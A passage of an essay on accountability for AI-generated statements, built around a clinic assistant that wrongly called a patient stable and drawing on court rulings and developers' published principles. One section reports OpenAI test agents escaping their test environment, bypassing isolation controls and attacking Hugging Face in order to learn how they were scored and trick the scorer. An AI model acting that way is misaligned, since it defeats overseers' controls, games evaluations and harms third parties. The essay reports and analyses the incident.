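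This means the duty can't simply be refused. However, Goetze also holds that entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to someone's identity. That helps explain why we expect more of a boy's parents than of his fellow citizens, but it also oddly implies that a clinic manager who considered the job a vocation would owe the daughter more than one who was only there for the salary. It would be better to base the duty on the role itself, as Goetze partly does when discussing professionals, because the daughter can know that she is dealing with the manager without knowing how the manager feels about the job.

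### What the manager could say about "stable"

Suppose the manager accepts all this and calls the daughter, who asks how anyone could have described her father as stable when his records show he has got worse since Tuesday.

According to Kiener, someone who wasn't at fault may need to give only a short answer, such as "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control". This might suit the lorry driver, because the parents want him to acknowledge what happened and nobody has offered them a reason. But the clinic gave the daughter a reason, and she objects to it. An assurance that everyone did their best doesn't tell her whether that reason was a good one.

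The manager can do better than that by opening the file. If it shows that her father has got worse, the manager can withdraw "stable" and reconsider the booking. If a nurse has marked the entry as another patient's, the manager can defend "stable". This would be a proper defence under Brandom's rules even if the assistant never saw the nurse's note, because someone who challenges a claim is asking what supports it, and that support can be found after the claim is made. Politicians regularly have to defend what their spokespeople have said, and nobody expects them to reconstruct what the spokesperson was thinking.

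But the manager can't honestly present the nurse's note as the reason for the assistant's reply. For Kiener, answering for one's conduct means explaining what good one saw in it, not listing its causes. The manager never thought about the father, so she saw nothing good in calling him stable. She can only explain why the clinic uses the assistant, perhaps because it replies at night when nobody is at the desk. That may be a good reason to use it, but it doesn't explain why the assistant called the father stable.

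The missing answer can matter to other families. Suppose the assistant favoured the other patient because he had written a longer message, and the manager then discovers that he also had chest pain. The booking was right, and the manager can justify it to the daughter. But if the manager lets her believe that chest pain was the assistant's reason, nobody will check whether message length affects bookings, and the next family to write briefly may lose out. A candid manager would say that there was a good reason for the booking but that she didn't know whether the assistant had acted on it.

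This leaves a smaller gap than Löhr's. Somebody can owe the daughter a defence or withdrawal of what the assistant told her, though there may be nobody who can speak for the reasoning that produced it.

### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

The assistant's reply combined a rule, that stable patients can wait, with a supposed fact, that the father was stable. It stated the supposed fact with no date and no sign of doubt. The clinic and the developer can each answer for part of the reply.

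| Part of the reply | What the clinic can address | What the developer can address |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Why it has the rule, and whether to make an exception | How it trained the model to weigh people's needs when it has no instructions |
| The facts | What the file contains, and which records the software loaded | How often the model overlooks information in its context |
| The wording | Whether its instructions called for short, reassuring replies | Whether its training encourages overconfident statements |

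If the clinic gave the assistant the rule, only the clinic can properly defend it. If the clinic gave no rule and the model filled the gap with a preference from its training, the developer knows more about where that preference came from. But the clinic still left the matter open, and the developer had no say in how this clinic ranks its patients.

Who has the relevant facts depends on what went wrong. If the software loaded records only up to Monday, the set-up is at fault, and the clinic can explain it or ask whoever built the booking system. If the model had Tuesday's entry but did not use it, the developer may have test results on errors of this kind. The daughter could learn from those results that the model misses, say, one entry in fifty, but not how her father is.

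The wording is the hardest part to defend, because nobody chose it. Given the probabilities imagined earlier, the software might have produced "unchanged" instead, which would have been just as wrong. Either company can still say whether the wording was acceptable. The clinic can require replies about a patient's condition to give the date of the latest record, and the developer can train its models to distinguish information they were given from assumptions.

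The daughter should therefore start with the clinic. It has the file, it can move the appointment and it invited her to write in. The clinic can pass her question to the developer if the problem is in the model. If it only tells her to contact the developer herself, it is using the division of labour to avoid answering.

### Developers' published principles

Developers publish statements about how their models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have. Among other things, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid conveying more confidence than it has. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists the five values that the guidance now follows: faithfulness to human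 intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

A developer that publishes such a standard can be held to it. If the clinic's assistant ran on Claude and wrote "stable" based on an old record, Anthropic couldn't easily claim that it wanted the model to behave this way. If its models did this all the time, people could fairly ask the company to improve the training or admit that it no longer held the principle. The document is like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, so when the model's conduct doesn't match it, the conduct needs correcting.

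This doesn't commit the developer to each thing the model writes. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every respect. Similarly, a music teacher who publishes the standard she expects of her pupils hasn't promised that they will never play a wrong note, and if a pupil does, the teacher isn't the one who played it. So these principles support the more modest claim that the developer should answer for how it trains its models and how well the training works. They offer little support for the view that the developer told the daughter her father was stable.

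It also matters how specific the principles are. In its October announcement, OpenAI said it had retired much of its detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgment where instructions run out. A broad value such as honesty covers situations that no list of rules could anticipate, including a booking assistant with an out-of-date file, but it is harder to show that a reply has breached it. An undated "stable" would have breached a rule that required a date. Without such a rule, the daughter could argue that the word wasn't transparent, and OpenAI could argue that it fairly summarized the records the model had.

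Another problem is that a company can change its standard after someone has relied on it. A developer that finds a principle mistaken ought to withdraw it, so a change isn't necessarily evasive. But a reply should be judged by the principles in force when the model wrote it, and complaints made under the old version still stand.

The constitution also says that businesses which build on Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and that by doing so they take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. This gives Anthropic a reason to complain to the clinic if the clinic uses the model badly. The daughter wasn't a party to that agreement, so it can't by itself reduce what either company owes her. If she wrote to Anthropic, it could usefully tell her only what it expects of its models and what it does when they fall short, and she would still need someone at the clinic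 to read Tuesday's entry.

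## How law and organisations make developers and deployers answer

Nickel expected law and custom to help settle who must answer for what a machine says, and courts have begun to do so. An early case concerned Jake Moffatt, who booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the fare paid and the bereavement fare.

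Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. But the airline's representative pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the page about bereavement travel, and the airline refused the refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In the passage of the 2024 ruling reproduced in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the suggestion "remarkable". It held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether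 it came from a static page or a chatbot.

With this reasoning, the tribunal treated the chatbot much like the leaflet in the clinic's waiting room, so it didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can assert anything. The tribunal also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that visitors shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*.

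The tribunal apparently received no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. It could find the airline liable without learning why the chatbot had got the policy wrong. The lack of an explanation may not have mattered much to Moffatt, who already had an admission and lacked only the money. The daughter's priorities are different, because a payment wouldn't tell her whether her father should have gone first.

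### Whose statement it was

In August 2025, Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included the association Campact, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and went to court. The court issued an interim order forbidding xAI to spread the claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. Each breach could cost the company up to €250,000.

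LG Hamburg (2025), the court that made the order, held that readers would take the post as a statement of fact even though an AI had written it. They might give it extra weight because Grok described its own statements as based on facts. The court held that xAI had to answer for the statement as operator of the account, and that the company had at least made the statement its own by presenting it there. Van Woudenberg and colleagues think that a chatbot's text has no author until somebody adopts it. The court treated running the account as adoption, even if nobody at xAI had read the post.

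This ruling would be hard to extend to Grok's apology a few months later. If every post on the account were xAI's own statement, the company would have both apologised for the image of the two girls and scorned the idea of apologising. The Hamburg court asked what an average reader would understand from the post. A reader who could see that a user had asked for "a defiant non-apology" probably wouldn't take the result as the company's position.

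xAI lost partly because it gave no reasons. Since the claim could damage Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true. The company had an opportunity to respond and submitted nothing on the point, so the court treated the claim as false. Under Brandom's rules, a speaker in that position ought to retract the claim, whereas xAI only had to stop spreading it. The order didn't require anyone to explain how Grok had come to write it.

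LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, examined the attribution of AI text more closely in a case about google.de. When someone typed in the name of a publishing business, the search engine suggested adding the German word for a scam. Its AI overview answered "Yes" and described the business's supposed tricks. Two publishers sued, complaining that the overview had confused them with unrelated companies. The court found that none of the linked pages made the connection.

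The court rejected the search engine operator's argument that it was only displaying other people's information. It treated the AI overview as the operator's own statement because the overview had its own wording and structure and included claims that none of the sources made. The operator had chosen to offer the AI, and only the operator could influence the algorithms behind it. For this kind of order, the publishers didn't have to prove the operator was at fault.

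The court also wanted to avoid something like a responsibility gap. If the operator had to act only on obvious violations, people harmed by a less obvious falsehood might have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages hadn't made the claim. That argument would be weak by itself, because the need for someone to answer doesn't show that it should be the operator. But the court had also found that the operator could compare the overview with its sources, and that it hadn't done so even after the publishers complained.

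### When blaming the machine is no defence

California has since barred defendants from making an argument similar to the one Air Canada made and lost. Its law AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, a US privacy organisation. It covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the father sued in California, neither the clinic nor the developer could defend itself by saying that the assistant had acted on its own.

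They wouldn't automatically be liable, though, because the statute still lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The clinic could argue that the other patient had chest pain, so the father would have had to wait anyway. The developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen that the model would overlook Tuesday's entry. AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming the machine, but a court could still conclude that nobody was liable, which leaves room for the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described.

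The section also doesn't make a defendant explain anything. European data protection law comes closer. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, noted that the law seemed to let people ask about the logic of algorithms that make important decisions about them, although courts had yet to interpret this right. The publishers in Munich couldn't use data protection law because it protects only natural persons, such as the father. The Munich court also considered the EU's AI Act and concluded that the parts that already applied gave the publishers only the option of complaining to a regulator, in addition to their ordinary legal remedies.

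Even if the clinic had to disclose the logic of its software, the daughter would still need someone to defend the decision or change it.

### The suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

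On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

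*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

METR and Redwood's finding helps to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but even a perfect account of the agents' reasoning wouldn't explain why OpenAI tested them as it did. Similarly, the daughter could learn exactly why the assistant wrote "stable" and still want to know why the clinic had let it fill appointments without a person checking.

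METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so they didn't examine how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In it, the company acknowledged that the models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and promised stricter isolation and more monitoring.

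Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The company had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

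### What a payment leaves unanswered

Bonta is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, and also for money. The money would include restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. Suppose that a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both. The penalties would come to

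80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court might count differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements, and giving up profits could cost far more. But OpenAI could pay any of these sums, or have an insurer or investor pay them, without telling anyone why it had tested the models as it did. Those reasons have to come from people who made the choices or are now prepared to defend them.

Lawsuits can also reveal reasons. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and a trial could require employees to testify. A company that may have to pay damages also has a motive to find out what went wrong and keep better records. In Hamburg, xAI had a direct incentive to support what Grok had written, because it would lose if it stayed silent.

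But the prospect of liability can also make a company less candid, because an honest account may help the other side prove its case. The receptionist has the same problem if she would lose more by admitting her mistake than by keeping quiet. A company can also settle a claim before it has to explain anything. If the clinic paid the father a few hundred pounds and the family dropped the complaint in return, the clinic would have met its liability, but the daughter would know no more than before.

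*Irresponsible Counselors* argues that when people ask chatbots for advice on their health or relationships, no human is straightforwardly answerable for that advice, and that concentrating on the developer's liability misses this. Responsibility is spread among designers, service providers, regulators and the users themselves. Even if a court makes one of them pay, the user may still have nobody to question about the advice.

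### What the daughter would need

Lima and colleagues use a definition of accountability from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable to a forum if it has to explain and justify its conduct to that forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. A court is such a forum, but it is slow. The Munich publishers first complained on 2 February and got their judgment on 28 May. The father needs an appointment this afternoon, so the clinic would have to provide a quicker forum.

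The daughter would first need a named person to talk to, perhaps the manager. When the publishers' lawyers emailed their complaint, the search engine's operator replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. The lawyers filled it in and about three weeks later received a request for more information. A form would record the daughter's complaint, but she couldn't ask follow-up questions or tell whether anyone had understood her.

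That person would need access to a record of what happened. Lima and colleagues build on a proposal by Cobbe and others called reviewability, which means recording relevant information at every stage of automated decision-making. Many of the choices that matter come from people, some of them before the software makes its first decision. Applied to the clinic, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the clinic could keep | What it could then tell the daughter |
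|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Why it wanted an assistant, and which decisions it reserved for staff | Why software was choosing between patients at all |
| Building | The developer's test results and the clinic's own | Whether anyone had checked that the assistant uses recent entries |
| Deployment | The instructions, the patient records loaded, the conversation, the model version and the booking | Whether Tuesday's entry reached the model |
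| Investigation | Earlier complaints and what changed after them | Whether other families had the same problem |

The clinic has to keep the deployment record at the time, because if it waits for a complaint and then asks the assistant what happened, it will only get a self-explanation. With the original text and the same model version, staff could rerun the booking many times with Tuesday's entry and many times without it. Suppose the father got the appointment in 90 per cent of runs with the entry and 10 per cent without it. If the log also showed that the software had loaded records only up to Monday, the manager could tell the daughter with some confidence that her father had probably missed the slot because of the missing entry. This would be much better than a guess, although it would show how the assistant tends to behave, not exactly what happened in the original run.

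The daughter couldn't see the whole record, because some of it would concern the other patient's health. The named person would have to read that part and tell her what confidentiality allows, perhaps only that the other patient's symptoms were more urgent. She would have to rely on someone else's reading of it. If she didn't trust the clinic, it could let a doctor from another practice read the same record.

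The named person would also need the power to change the decision. Air Canada admitted that its chatbot's words were misleading, but Moffatt still needed a tribunal to get any money. If the manager could explain the mistake but not reopen the booking, the daughter would be no better off than the stranded passengers at Vallor and Vierkant's airline desk. If the appointment had already passed, the manager would need the power to find another.

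A manager who had the power to reassign an appointment but couldn't check the file might give it to whichever family complained more forcefully. A person, rather than a model, would then be giving in to pressure. The other patient should also have a chance to respond before losing an appointment he had been promised.

Staff would only have to review the decisions that people challenged, so the reviews need not use up the staff time that the clinic bought the assistant to save. If the assistant made 1,000 bookings a week, families challenged 2 per cent of them and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take one person 5 hours a week. If families challenged half of the bookings, the clinic couldn't keep up with the reviews, but that many challenges would be good evidence that it shouldn't be using the assistant for bookings.

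### When an explanation moves the blame

Suppose the manager reads the record and writes to the daughter, "Your father would have had the appointment if you had told us by noon that he was getting worse." This might be true and might help her next time, but it suggests that he missed the appointment because she was slow to report something the clinic should already have known from Tuesday's entry.

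Lima and colleagues argue that explanations of automated decisions can shift blame onto the people those decisions affect. They are mainly concerned with explanations produced after a decision. An explanation of what would have changed the result can make people look as if they had controlled it, even though they often didn't. For example, someone who learns that a bank refused her a loan because she had too little collateral may have no way of getting more.

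Explanations can also shift blame onto the machine. A system that gives reasons looks more like someone who acted on them, so people may blame it and overlook the company behind it. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems and human judges about equally for bail decisions. They worry that companies could use explanations to make scapegoats of the machine or the people affected.

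Part of this is a prediction. People blame algorithms whether or not the algorithms' decisions are explained, and Lima and colleagues infer from research on how people judge intentions and abilities that explanations would increase the blame. But companies have tried to shift responsibility onto the people affected. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website, and the tribunal rejected that argument. In Munich, the search engine's operator argued that users knew they shouldn't trust AI text blindly and could check the links. The court rejected this too, adding that the overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

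Giving the daughter no explanation would protect her from this kind of blame, but it would also make the decision harder to contest. Lima and colleagues instead recommend that explanations avoid emphasising the algorithm's role as an agent, and that developers test them on the people who will receive them. They also prefer systems whose workings people can follow from the start. They call for binding regulation because they doubt that companies will voluntarily take on enough responsibility.

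The manager could follow part of this advice by changing one sentence to "We had a record from Tuesday, and our software didn't load it," which explains what went wrong without blaming the daughter or the assistant. The manager could then offer the daughter's father another appointment and mention separately that families can call before noon if someone gets worse.
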